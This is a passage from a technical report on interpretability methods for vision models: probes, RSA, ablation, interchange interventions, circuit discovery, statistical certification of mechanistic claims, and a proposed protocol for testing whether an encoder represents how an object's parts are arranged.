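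RSA has the advantage of covering many probes at once. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that a linear probe examines a single direction in the activations, while the full matrix of distances captures what any linear readout could extract, provided that noise is equally strong in all directions. Networks A and B show why noise matters. Without it, a probe can recover the first input perfectly from either network. If every hidden unit has independent noise with variance σ², the error has variance σ² in A, where the probe reads one unit, and 2σ² in B, where it has to subtract one unit from another. The matrices therefore reflect a real difference in how well the information withstands noise, though this difference may not matter in a network without noise.

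*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) offers a practical defence of probes, noting that researchers have used the directions that probes find to steer models' behaviour as well as to read their activations. A direction that a probe can read is therefore often a good place to start looking for one that the model uses. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) similarly count a pattern of activity as a representation if researchers can reliably decode the expected information from it and if changing it alters behaviour in the expected way. Probes and RSA can help to find patterns worth putting to the second test.

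RSA is most informative when researchers build a matrix from each hypothesis and test which one fits the network best. For a network that passes the anagrams, one matrix could record how far two animals' outlines overlap, another whether both have pointed ears, and a third whether they belong to the same category. The three would be hard to separate on ordinary photographs, because two wolves usually have similar outlines and pointed ears as well as the same category. The test would need images in which these properties don't occur together, such as wolves with their ears hidden and cats in a wolf's pose.

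## What can be learned by intervening on a network's parts?

To find out whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers change something inside it and see how the output changes. For example, the two networks that copy their input give the same output as each other for every input, but an intervention can distinguish them. Suppose both receive the input (1, 1), and the first hidden unit is set to zero before the output layer reads it. Network A, whose hidden units hold the two inputs separately, then returns (0, 1). Network B, whose first hidden unit holds their sum, returns (−1, 1), because its output layer now subtracts the second input from zero instead of from the sum.

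### Removing, swapping and isolating parts

A hypothetical network distinguishes wolves from elephants using three detectors, one each for ears, muzzle and legs. Each detector's activation is 1 for a picture of a wolf and 0 for a picture of an elephant. The network answers "wolf" if the activations sum to at least 2, and "elephant" otherwise.

Ablation removes a part of the network, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many images. If the network then stops answering "wolf", the part was necessary for that answer, at least while everything else stayed the same. Ablating the ear detector reduces the total from 3 to 2, so the answer is still "wolf", and the same happens with the muzzle or leg detector. No single detector is necessary, although the network relies only on these detectors. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a part does nothing,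 because other parts may compensate. Ablating several parts together can reveal such compensation, but the number of combinations grows quickly. ViT-Base has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million triples.

An interchange copies activations from a run on one image, the source, into a run on another, the base. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical account of such methods, attributes the operation to papers by Geiger and colleagues from 2020 and 2021. Suppose the base is the elephant and the source is the wolf. Copying only the ear detector's activation gives a total of 1, so the answer remains "elephant". Copying the activations of both the ear and muzzle detectors gives 2 and changes the answer to "wolf", so those two activations are together sufficient to change the answer in that run. Copying from the elephant into the wolf tests for necessity, as ablation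 does, but uses values that the detectors actually produce.

A circuit is a set of components claimed to carry out a task. It is sufficient if the network can still do the task when everything outside the circuit is switched off or carries activations from an image without a wolf. The ear and muzzle detectors are sufficient together, but so are the ear and leg detectors, and the muzzle and leg detectors. Each pair is also necessary as a whole, since disabling both of its detectors leaves a total of 1 and the network no longer answers "wolf". The network therefore has three different circuits that are each both sufficient and necessary.

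None of these tests shows what activates the ear detector. It might respond only to ears directly above a muzzle, or to ears anywhere in the image, in which case the network could ignore how the parts are arranged.

### Swapping the shape of an object

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) used interchange to study shape in vision transformers. They trained existing models further on pictures of two small objects, which came in 16 shapes and 16 colours. The models had to answer "same" if the objects matched in both shape and colour, and "different" otherwise. CLIP and DINOv2 models were right on at least 97 per cent of new pictures.

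The researchers then took a picture of two objects that differed only in shape. They replaced the model's shape information for one object with that from another picture, so that the two shapes should match. If they had found the right activations, the model would now answer "same". They searched for these activations with Distributed Alignment Search, which learns which directions in the activations to copy without changing the model's weights. In the early layers of CLIP, the method found separate directions for shape and colour, and the researchers could change either property without disturbing the other.

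This is better evidence of use than a successful probe, because the model's answer changed in the predicted way. But each object fitted within one patch or a block of four, so we learn little from the experiment about how a transformer relates a wolf's ears to its legs. The comparison also worked only for values fairly similar to those that real pictures produce. When Lepori and colleagues inserted the same artificial value into both objects, the model often answered "same" if the value was a sum of real ones, but not if it was random.

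### A circuit for one category

Circuit finding starts from the whole network and removes the parts that aren't needed for the task. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) does this for ViT-Base and a version of CLIP. It describes a transformer as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and the small networks that process each patch's list of numbers. The edges carry each node's output to later nodes, and a circuit is a subset of these edges.

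To find the circuit for wolves, one would need pairs of images: a photograph of a wolf, x, and a copy, x̃, in which a program has cut out the wolf and filled the gap with plausible background. The input to a node v is then

input to v = Σ [i·r(x) + (1 − i)·r(x̃)],

where the sum runs over all earlier nodes that feed v, r is an earlier node's output, and i is 1 if the edge between them belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. Edges in the circuit thus carry information about the wolf, and the others carry only background. The method tries removing one edge after another, and makes a removal permanent if the score for "wolf" hardly suffers. Żukowska and colleagues call the final circuit faithful if the network's accuracy stays within a chosen margin of the original.

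Their circuits were up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods. They also ran the opposite test on circuits for typographic attacks, in which a word written on an object leads CLIP to name the word instead of the object. Suppressing the activity in such a circuit helped CLIP resist the attack, which shows that the circuit contributed to the mistake.

A faithful wolf circuit would carry whatever distinguishes a wolf from background, which need not be its shape, because cutting out the wolf removes its fur, ears and outline together. The comparison would be more specific if the second image were the elephant made from the same tiles, since the two images would then differ only in the arrangement of the tiles, the joins between them and the cropped edges. The circuit found can also depend on the order in which parts are removed. In the invented network, the method would discard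 whichever detector it tried first and keep the other two as the circuit.

### Which patches need to exchange information

A vision transformer can combine information from different patches only through attention. Doshi and colleagues used this to find out where a network relates the distant parts of an object anagram. They compared DINOv2-B/14 with the supervised ViT-B/16, which had passed far fewer pairs.

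Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one block at a time, without retraining the network. The "attend inside" mask let each patch receive information only from patches within a radius of one or two steps, counted along rows and columns, while the "attend outside" mask let it receive information only from patches beyond that radius. The class token could always attend to every patch. They measured how similar the class token remained to its normal state and how many pairs the network still passed.

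In DINOv2, restricting attention to patches inside the radius greatly changed the class token and lowered the CSS. The drop was largest in the middle blocks and much smaller in the early and late ones. Restricting attention to patches outside the radius made little or no difference. ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches, but its CSS also had less room to fall, so the class token is the better basis for comparing the two models.

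The drop from masking a middle block is strong evidence because the mask affected only that block. The other blocks could still combine distant patches, and the class token could still collect information from the whole image, but neither made up for the loss. The small effects elsewhere are harder to interpret. Doshi and colleagues suggest that early blocks process patches locally, middle blocks reinterpret them in context and late blocks gather the results. But masking an early block may do little harm because later blocks can do the same work.

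Doshi and colleagues conclude that attention beyond at least two patches is "necessary and sufficient" for the class token and the CSS. The evidence for sufficiency is weaker than it sounds. DINOv2 divides the image into 256 patches, and a radius of two covers at most 13 of them. The inside mask therefore blocks about 95 per cent of the patches, while the outside mask blocks only about 5 per cent and unsurprisingly has little effect. A fairer comparison would allow attention to 13 randomly chosen distant patches.

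"Distant" also covers a wide range, including patches only three steps (42 pixels) apart, which is less than the 64-pixel width of an uncropped tile. The masks therefore do not distinguish relations across the whole animal from those between neighbouring tiles or within one tile. Masks that allow only certain distances, such as three to five steps or more than eight, could separate these cases. Applying the same masks to ordinary photographs would show whether the middle blocks matter especially for anagrams or for recognition in general.

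### What the middle blocks encode

Even with these controls, the masks would show only where the network combines distant patches, not what it encodes there. The middle blocks might assemble an outline, record that the ears are above the muzzle, or only mark which patches belong to the animal. Blocking distant attention could disrupt any of these.

In their 2026 conference abstract, *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi and colleagues call the middle blocks "causally indispensable". They argue that in networks with a high CSS, the activations in these blocks preserve the spatial layout of the patches, while what they encode about each patch's content comes to reflect the rest of the image.

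*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) presents the evidence for this account in more detail. It splits each patch's activations into three parts: the average over all patches and images, the difference between that average and the average for the patch's position, and the remainder, which the paper calls content. The positional parts kept the form of a two-dimensional grid through every layer of DINOv2, but had collapsed almost to a line by layer 5 of a supervised ViT-B/16. DINOv2's content also changed more between early and late layers, which fits the idea that it absorbs context.

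The account is plausible, but this part rests on measured activations, not on an intervention. The two networks also differ in many ways besides their positional parts, including their training. A direct test would flatten DINOv2's positional grid into a line in the middle layers and count how many anagrams the network still passes. If the score hardly fell, the grid would be a poor explanation of DINOv2's advantage.

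### States that no image produces

An attention mask can put a network into a state that no image would produce. If the program rescales the remaining attention weights to add up to 1, as is usual, five patches share the weight that 256 normally share under the strictest mask. The later blocks did not learn to process the resulting activations. The CSS might therefore drop because these activations are unusual, not because the network needed information from distant patches.

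Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common kinds of intervention produce activations unlike the natural ones. They also constructed a small example in which such activations lead to a false conclusion. A layer has three ReLU units, and the network outputs "A" if their activations sum to more than zero. Inputs of class A activate the first or second unit, while inputs of class B activate none. No natural input activates the third unit.

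A researcher might take the average difference between the activations for A and B in the layer before and add it to the activations for a B input. The answer changes to "A", but for one of the two B inputs it changes only because the third unit becomes active, which opens a pathway that plays no part in the network's normal operation. The change therefore doesn't confirm that the network uses this difference to tell the classes apart.

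Interchange reduces the problem of unnatural activations but does not remove it. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge, but combining the first activation of (r, 0) with the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, with enough swaps, this happens for almost any shape the natural activations might form.

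Unnatural states are not always harmful. If the difference has no effect on the later layers, it doesn't change the output. Whether it is harmful also depends on the claim, since a change that doesn't matter for a claim about the output may still mislead someone who wants to know how a particular layer works. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations from their natural range and repeating the intervention in different contexts. In one language model, they reduced this divergence without making the intervention less accurate.

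Similar masks did little harm in early and late blocks, so strange attention does not always ruin recognition. This partly answers the objection to the attention masks, though the middle blocks could still be more fragile. A stronger experiment would leave attention intact but replace what each patch receives from distant patches with what it would receive from the same positions in the elephant image. General damage could stop the network from recognising the wolf, but it would be unlikely to make the network repeatedly classify the image as an elephant.

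### Attention heads that affect contours and shape

Some studies from 2026 intervene on individual attention heads. One of them, *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), concerns convexity, the tendency to see a region that bulges outwards as the object and its surroundings as background. It trained linear probes on 25 transformers to separate object patches from background patches in photographs. For many of the models, the probes worked nearly as well after random textures replaced the originals. For most, the probes also favoured the convex side of a plain curved border, so shape-based information about which region is the object is widely available in these models.

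Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, intervened on BEiT, a transformer trained to fill in hidden patches of images, to study how it comes to favour convex shapes. They drew darts, which are triangles with a notch cut into one side, and hid the notch. BEiT usually completed the triangle. They identified an attention head in the first layer that pushed weakly towards this convex completion. When they multiplied its output by 0.3, BEiT tended to leave the notch open.

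However, Arnold and Gröbner tried several heads, each with multipliers from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and a search that broad could find a striking effect partly by chance. The head might also have a more general function, such as continuing whatever surrounds a hidden patch. Testing it on hidden regions without a notch would help to show whether it does.

Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, looked for attention heads that follow a contour from one patch to the next. They rotated a patch on the edge of a coloured blob in and out of alignment with its neighbours, and measured how much attention it received from them. Some heads attended to the patch much more when the edges lined up. These heads were mostly in the first four layers, which fits Doshi and colleagues' suggestion that early blocks work locally.

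Tartaglini and Lepori then replaced the output of the five most sensitive heads with its average. This made it harder for a probe to tell whether two patches belonged to the same object, and the loss was greater for intact blobs than for scrambled ones. Ablating random heads often had a less selective effect, but the published comparison shows the layer with the most selective effect in each model, which favours the hypothesis. The experiment measured a probe's accuracy, so it shows that the heads help to create this information but doesn't show that the network needs it to name an object.

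Such heads compare edges on either side of a patch border, so a network would also need them to exploit the joins between anagram tiles. Ablating them in SigLIP and counting the pairs it still passed would test whether its high CSS depends on the joins.

*Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) shows how two interventions on an image generator can support each other. Blocking one head's attention to the words for a spatial relation reduced the share of images with the right relation from 67 to 33 per cent. Blocking a different head's attention to the word for an object reduced the accuracy of object shapes from 90 to 76 per cent. Other heads had little effect on either measure, so the drops are unlikely to come from general damage to the network. Most shapes were still right, however, so the second head helps but is not strictly necessary. These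 results are for drawing a described scene, and recognising one may require different computations.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even a complete set of interventions may leave more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this on networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three units each, computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

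They tested two strategies. The first, "where-then-what", finds a circuit and then interprets it. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the units' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

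The second strategy, "what-then-where", is to start with an algorithm and search the network for units that match its steps. In an interchange test, researchers swap an intermediate value in the algorithm and the activations of the matching units in the network, then check whether the two still give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm, so the test did not establish which algorithm the network used or where in the network it ran.

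Some of these explanations conflict less than they seem to. For one circuit in a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations. Half label one unit "not both inputs" and half label it "neither input". The published thresholds imply that the unit's activation is highest when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. A threshold between the lower two levels gives the first label, and one between the upper two gives the second. The unit therefore reflects how many inputs are 1, and both labels are simplifications. But the choice of threshold cannot explain why many different sets of units can each compute XOR.

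The second network also shows how much an intervention can rule out. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 logical formulas for XOR that a network of that depth could follow. All 56 give the right output for every input, so a behavioural test could not eliminate any of them. The interchange test eliminated 52 and left four candidates.

Larger networks could be explained in more ways. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and units rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, though the trend was no longer significant beyond four gates. This somewhat supports the idea that harder tasks leave fewer possible explanations. Vision models are far larger than these networks and are trained on far harder tasks, so it is unclear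 which effect would dominate. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues take a pragmatic view of their own result, suggesting that several explanations may be acceptable if each one predicts what the network will do or helps people to control it. For example, an engineer who wants to stop CLIP from reading words on objects needs a circuit that works, even if others would too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the mechanisms inside networks, similarly distinguishes pragmatic research, which aims at useful interventions, from ambitious research, which aims at complete understanding.

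This reply does not help someone who claims that a network encodes a wolf's outline and not a list of its parts. That person needs to know which explanation is true, and the competing explanations may make the same predictions in every test so far. Certifying that a circuit succeeds often enough would not settle the question either, since several circuits could meet that standard. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states, including those of the parts it leaves out, and testing it against several criteria. In the invented wolf network, all three pairs of detectors would fail the first requirement, because each pair ignores a detector that can affect the answer.

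### Three kinds of evidence compared

| Evidence | What it can refute | What it leaves open | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural scores | That a network's answers ignore the arrangement of parts | Which strategy produces the answers, and how the network encodes shape | Treating a high score as proof of one strategy when others would earn it too |
| Activation measurements | That a layer lacks certain information in a simple format, or that two layers have the same similarities between images | Whether later layers use the information | Assuming that readable information is used, or that a weak signal is unimportant |
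| Interventions | That an answer does not depend on a certain part, or that the network follows a proposed algorithm | What the part encodes, and which of several successful circuits or algorithms is the right one | Mistaking damage from an unnatural state for lost information, or concluding that a part does nothing when others compensate for it |

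## What would it take to certify a representation?

Benchmark scores, activation measurements and interventions can all lead a researcher to a false conclusion, and a certificate has to limit how often this happens. In November 2026, He and colleagues worked out when an experiment can certify a claim about a network's inner workings, and how many trials it needs. The BOUNDED-RS protocol, from the same month, specifies what evidence a researcher needs before claiming that a network represents something.

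### How much one trial can reveal

He et al. define a network's mechanism, θ, as the rule by which its state produces its next state. A claim has the form F > c, where F is a quantity calculated from the mechanism and c is a threshold. For example, F could be how often copying a set of units' activations from one run into another also transfers the answer, and c could be 90 per cent. The claim is false for any mechanism with F at or below c. An experiment consists of actions. In each action, the researcher sets the input or some activations, lets the network run, and records chosen parts of it.

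A certificate of level α is a rule for deciding, after each trial, whether to stop and assert the claim. If the claim is false, the probability of ever asserting it must be at most α. This bound must hold for every mechanism that would make the claim false, however long the experiment runs and however the researcher picks the next action. Researchers can therefore check the results after each trial and stop once the evidence is strong enough, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval.

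Whether a certificate is possible depends on how closely a falsifying mechanism can imitate the true one. Let P(a, θ) be the probabilities of the possible outcomes of action a under mechanism θ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much evidence an average trial gives for the true mechanism θ over a rival θ′. If the researcher spends a share wₐ of the trials on action a, the information distance is

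D*(θ) = max over w of { min over θ′ of Σ wₐ KL(P(a, θ) ‖ P(a, θ′)) },

where θ′ ranges over the falsifying mechanisms and their limits. D* is thus the evidence per trial against the closest falsifying mechanism, under the best allocation of trials. Its unit is the nat, and three nats correspond to odds of about 20 to 1.

A certificate that is sure to eventually assert a true claim needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. For α = 0.05 the natural logarithm is about 3, so with D* = 0.01 the minimum is about 300 trials. A researcher who could run only 100 would certify the true claim at most 56 per cent of the time with any certificate. If D* = 0, no number of trials is enough, and a certificate would assert the claim with probability at most 5 per cent even though it is true.

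A D* of 0.01 is realistic. It roughly corresponds to a set of units that carries the answer along in 94 per cent of trials, with a threshold of 90 per cent. If the true rate is 92 per cent, D* falls to 0.0024 and the minimum rises to about 1,260 trials, so halving the gap between the true rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the minimum. Real certificates need more trials than the minimum, with a median of 2.3 times as many for 1,199 claims about one language model and up to 20 times as many elsewhere. Researchers can estimate the number of trials from a pilot study. When He and colleagues predicted this number before testing, 89 per cent of 220 certificates fell within the predicted range.

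### Same output, different wiring

D* is zero if some falsifying mechanism gives the same results as the true one for every allowed action. To illustrate this, He and colleagues use two networks of four units, each of which is on or off. In the recurrent network, each unit takes input from the other three and should turn on if an odd number of them are on. The units follow this rule between 78 and 85 per cent of the time. The feed-forward network is a chain in which the first unit is set by a coin toss and each later unit copies the one before it with 69.7 per cent reliability.

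The experimenter sets the first unit and reads the output two updates later. In the chain, the signal goes through two copying steps. The output equals the input if both steps are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.697² + 0.303² = 57.8 per cent of the time. In the recurrent network, the signal travels through all three other units and back to the first. The effects of the other units' starting states cancel, and the output again equals the input 57.8 per cent of the time. The networks match for all 16 starting states.

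The researchers describe the difference between the recurrent network and the chain using integrated information, a quantity from a theory of consciousness. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. No amount of input-output data at this delay can certify that a network's integrated information is above zero.

Recording one internal unit is enough to tell the networks apart. After one update, the chain's second unit depends only on the first, while the recurrent network's second unit also depends on the third and fourth. Suppose the experimenter sets all four units to each combination equally often and records the second unit with a sensor that errs 10 per cent of the time. If the recurrent network is the true one, an average trial gives about 0.17 nats in its favour, and the expected evidence reaches 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces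 this to about four trials.

The outputs of these two networks match only at a delay of two updates, so a test at another delay could tell them apart. But for any recurrent network and any delay, there is a feed-forward network with the same outputs at that delay. The two networks that copy their input are a harder case because no behavioural test can tell them apart.

### Circuits of two, three or four units

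He and colleagues also studied networks that had learned a task by ordinary training. They trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read a sequence of zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones so far was odd. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy.

To find out which units carry the running result, the researchers ran a network on two different beginnings of a sequence and copied the activations of some units from one run into the other. The network then read the rest of the sequence. The copy succeeded if the network's answer was right for the beginning that supplied the activations. Circuit size is the number of units in the smallest set that succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. Ten of the networks had a circuit size of two, 19 had three and one had four. These sizes are exact because the networks were small enough to test every set of units on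 all 512 combinations of beginnings and endings.

Language models varied in the same way. One task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small needed three attention heads for this, while five models with the same architecture needed two each, although all six were between 98.9 and 99.8 per cent accurate. During one training run of another model, Pythia-160m, the smallest sufficient set the researchers found grew from one head to five while accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent. A certificate of circuit size therefore applies only to the weights tested and may no longer hold after further training.

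Circuit size can also exaggerate small differences between networks. If the threshold is 90 per cent, and the best pair of units succeeds 90.1 per cent of the time in one network and 89.9 per cent in another, the first has a circuit of two units and the second a circuit of at least three. Certification takes more work when success rates are this close to the threshold, so claims about such networks are hard to certify.

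Estimates from small samples are unreliable for the same reason. The 38 per cent rate of false claims from 100 prompts came from GPT-2 small and the five models like it. For the recurrent networks, the researchers simulated testing 42 candidate sets, 32 times each, when no set truly exceeded the threshold. At least one set appeared to exceed it between 87 and 100 per cent of the time, but the certificate made a false claim in at most 1.4 per cent of audits.

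### One example or every alternative

A researcher can certify that some set of at most three parts suffices by finding one such set. D* then depends only on the best set, and the work grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a longer list adds little. To certify that no smaller set suffices, the researcher has to rule out every one, and the work for each adds up.

Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with 336 attention heads, names the capitals of countries with 100 per cent accuracy. It took 100 trials to certify that some set of at most three heads carries the answer more than 90 per cent of the time. Ruling out every single head took 800 trials. Ruling out all 56,280 pairs took about 114,000, as most pairs failed so clearly that two trials each were enough. Together, these certificates establish that the circuit has exactly three heads. The same method gave exactly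 two for the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B. At two trials per set, ruling out every set of three heads in ViT-Base would take about a million trials.

A circuit can look minimal even when a smaller one would work. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which the correct output is x₂, one of two binary inputs. One circuit takes the exclusive-or of x₂ and two copies of x₁, which cancel. Removing any one part breaks the circuit, so a search that removes parts one at a time would stop there. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves a one-part circuit that always gives the correct output.

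Even knowing a circuit's exact size does not tell us what its parts represent. Suppose that copying the outputs of three attention heads from a run on an elephant anagram into a run on the wolf changes a model's answer to "elephant". The heads might encode the elephant's outline, or they might come late in the network and carry only the finished answer. Certifying that no two heads are enough would not tell us which is true. Other sets of three might also work, just as Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits for the same task in one tiny network.

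### Four verdicts on a representation

Cao and Wang (2026), in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, test directly what a network represents. They trained T5 language models to translate sentences into logical formulas. A model that can handle both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" may record who fills which role in its activations, or it may rely on shortcuts. Their protocol, BOUNDED-RS, gives one of four verdicts on an explanation the researcher declared in advance.

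| Verdict | Evidence | What a researcher may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | A readout of the information is weak or unstable | The tests did not support the representation, though it may exist |
| Present-only | The readout beats its controls, but the evidence from interventions is insufficient | The information is there, but its use is unproven |
| Causal-use | The readout and the interventions beat their controls, and the validity checks pass | The network represents the information and uses it, as far as these tests go |
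| Undetermined | The evidence is incomplete or conflicting, or two verdicts fit it almost equally well | Nothing yet |

"Present-only" corresponds roughly to usable information and "Causal-use" to used information, the second and third levels of representation that Baker and colleagues distinguish. Correct answers show only that there is an ability that needs explaining, and they count for at most 4 per cent of the decision.

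The protocol uses three interventions. Researchers copy the information between matched sentences, remove it, or copy it from an easy sentence into a hard one with the same meaning to see whether this corrects a wrong answer. Each intervention must have a larger effect than the strongest control, such as copying the wrong role. To guard against misleading effects, the protocol also requires that the altered activations look natural in more than 60 per cent of cases and that more than half of the effects occur on the sentences where the explanation predicts them. Cao and Wang set these thresholds using networks of known status before interpreting any others.

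The explanation that T5 uses activations for roles received the verdict "Causal-use" in all five training runs. A rival explanation, based on more distributed geometric structure, received "Unsupported" because none of the 36 structures the researchers had listed passed. This verdict covers only those 36 structures.

To measure the protocol's reliability, Cao and Wang applied it to 41 cases in which they knew whether the network used the information. The network used it in seven of them. Among the other 34, treating all readable information as used produced 13 false claims, relying on interventions without the validity checks produced seven, and the full protocol produced one. The full protocol also recognised all seven cases in which the network used the information, and it returned "Undetermined" for six of the 41.

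This is a large improvement, but one error in 34 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15 per cent. BOUNDED-RS is not a certificate, because nothing guarantees a limit on its errors. It was least reliable at recognising information that is present but unused, identifying it in only two of five test networks. This weakness would matter for shape, because networks such as AlexNet contain readable shape information that has little effect on their labels.

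Researchers could combine the two approaches, using BOUNDED-RS to choose which comparisons to make and certificates to limit the error in each. But He and colleagues tested their method on language models and small artificial networks, and Cao and Wang tested theirs only on T5. Neither group studied how a vision model represents shape.

### A protocol for the arrangement of parts

The following protocol was put together for this report from these sources and has not been tried. It is meant to test the claim that an image encoder represents how an object's parts are arranged and uses that information to name the object.

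Object anagrams alone cannot establish that a model's activations represent how an object's parts are arranged. If copying activations from the elephant image into the model's processing of the wolf image makes it answer "elephant", those activations may have carried the arrangement or only the name. Telling these apart requires images in which the parts and their arrangement vary independently, as they do across four everyday objects.

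| Body | Handle on the side | Handle on top |
|---|---|---|
| Cylinder | Mug | Bucket |
| Box | Drawer | Suitcase |

SigLIP could choose among these four names because its training matched images with captions. The precise claim is that some of its activations record whether the handle is on the side or on top, in the same way for cylinders and boxes, and that these activations affect the name it chooses.

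For each rival explanation of a model's behaviour, researchers would need a matched image that could show that the explanation is wrong. They would generate these images by computer so that each one differs from the original in one respect.

| Rival explanation | Matched image or test |
|---|---|
| The encoder recognises local features where the handle meets the body | The same object with a small gap between handle and body |
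| It uses the handle's place in the frame | The whole object shifted, so that the handle lies where it would in the other arrangement |
| It uses the direction in which the handle curves | The handle turned without moving it |
| It uses colour or texture | The same object in another material |
| The activations carry the object's name | Activations copied from an object with a different body |

The encoder must first name the four objects correctly, including the versions with a gap. If it cannot, the test stops because there is no ability to explain.

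To test whether handle position can be read out of the representation, researchers train a linear probe to tell side handles from top handles using only mugs and buckets, then test it on drawers and suitcases. A probe that had only learned to tell mugs from buckets would not be expected to succeed on these new objects. The probe must also stay accurate when the object shifts or the handle turns, and do better than both a probe on an untrained encoder and one trained with shuffled labels.

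**Interventions.** The main test is to copy the activations that supposedly record the handle's position from a suitcase into a run on a mug. Each of the four possible answers has a different meaning:

- "Bucket" means that the activations carried the arrangement, because a bucket is a cylinder with its handle on top.
- "Suitcase" means that they carried the name or the whole object.
- "Drawer" means that they carried the shape of the body.
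- "Mug" means that they carried nothing that changed the answer.

In a second test, the researchers replace the same activations with their average. The encoder should then confuse mugs with buckets but still tell mugs from drawers. In a third test, they partly hide a bucket's handle so that the encoder misidentifies the bucket. Copying the activations from a clear image of a suitcase should restore the answer "bucket".

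**Controls.** Copying an equally large but randomly chosen part of the activations should rarely produce "bucket". Copying from an image of a drawer should leave the answer "mug", because mugs and drawers both have their handles on the side. The altered activations should also be realistic, resembling those for a real bucket.

Before testing SigLIP, the researchers would set their thresholds on three small encoders whose use of the handle's position is already known. The first would be trained to predict names that depend on that position. The second would be trained to name only the body, so the handle's position would probably be readable from its representation but unused. The third would be trained on images without handles.

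| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The probe fails on drawers and suitcases, or does no better than its controls | Unsupported |
| The probe works, but copying changes "mug" to "bucket" no more often than the controls do | Present-only |
| The probe works, but copying produces "suitcase" | Present-only, since the copied activations carried more than the arrangement |
| The probe works, copying produces "bucket" more often than any control, and the validity checks pass | Causal-use |
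| Copying produces "bucket", but the altered activations look unnatural or the tests conflict | Undetermined |

To certify the main result, the researchers could declare that copying produces the predicted name for more than 80 per cent of the image pairs their program generates. Certifying this claim takes at least 82 trials on average if the true rate is 90 per cent, and at least 2,300 if the true rate is 82 per cent, which is still feasible with generated images.

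Researchers could also certify an intervention's advantage over its controls. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) bounds the difference between two explanations by testing both on the same inputs, and the same method would work for an intervention and its control. If each required result is certified at the 5 per cent level, the risk of wrongly claiming that they all hold is also at most 5 per cent, because researchers could make that error only by certifying a false result.

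An encoder could use the arrangement of parts and still fail this protocol. For example, it might store a separate outline for each of the four objects. Buckets and suitcases would then share no activations for "handle on top", so copying would not produce "bucket". A negative verdict would be correct for the declared encoding but would not show that the encoder ignores arrangement.

### How far the certificate reaches

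A certificate covers only the kinds of images and interventions that the researcher has declared. Asiaee shows how much the choice of interventions matters by comparing a network that reads handwritten digits with simplified versions of it. The test swaps activations between two images in both networks and checks whether the networks still give the same answer. One simplified version kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer. When each of these had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99.0 per cent of the time, and 64 trials were enough to certify agreement of at least 90 per cent. When the chance was 50 per cent, they agreed only 68.9 per cent of the time, and none of the simplified versions could pass.

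The mug certificate would also depend on the choice of images, because it would describe an average over the viewpoints, sizes and materials that the program generates. An encoder could fail on every mug seen from directly above and still pass if such views were rare. Extending the certificate to photographs, or to the arrangement of a wolf's ears and legs, would require further tests.

For small networks, a proof can show that a claim holds for every image in a region, not just on average. Hadad and colleagues looked for circuits in four small vision models, including one that classifies traffic signs. They required a circuit's output to stay close to the full network's for every image within a small distance of the ones tested. Circuits found by sampling met this standard in 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of cases. Circuits found with a verification program always met it and were only slightly larger,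 but for one model each took about 50 minutes to find, compared with a fraction of a second by sampling. Such programs cannot yet handle the largest vision models. The proofs also cover only slight changes to the pixels, so a proof for one picture of a mug would not cover the same mug turned around.

The researcher also has to decide which differences between networks count. A claim about what is linearly readable is true of both networks that copy their input, but the claim that each hidden unit holds one input is true only of network A. The mug protocol looks for combinations of activations rather than single units, so it treats encoders that differ only by an invertible linear mixture as equivalent. That is reasonable for testing whether an encoder uses arrangement, but it would be too lenient for testing whether each unit has one function.

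The hardest obstacle is a rival explanation that nobody has thought of. Suppose the encoder records only whether something sticks out above the body. In the images described so far, this is true exactly when the handle is on top. Every readout and intervention would then give the same result as if the encoder recorded the handle's position, so D* for that more specific claim would be zero and more trials of the same kind would not help. Adding images of a mug with a spoon standing in it, or a bucket with its handle hanging down, would separate the two explanations. D* could then become positive, making more trials useful again.
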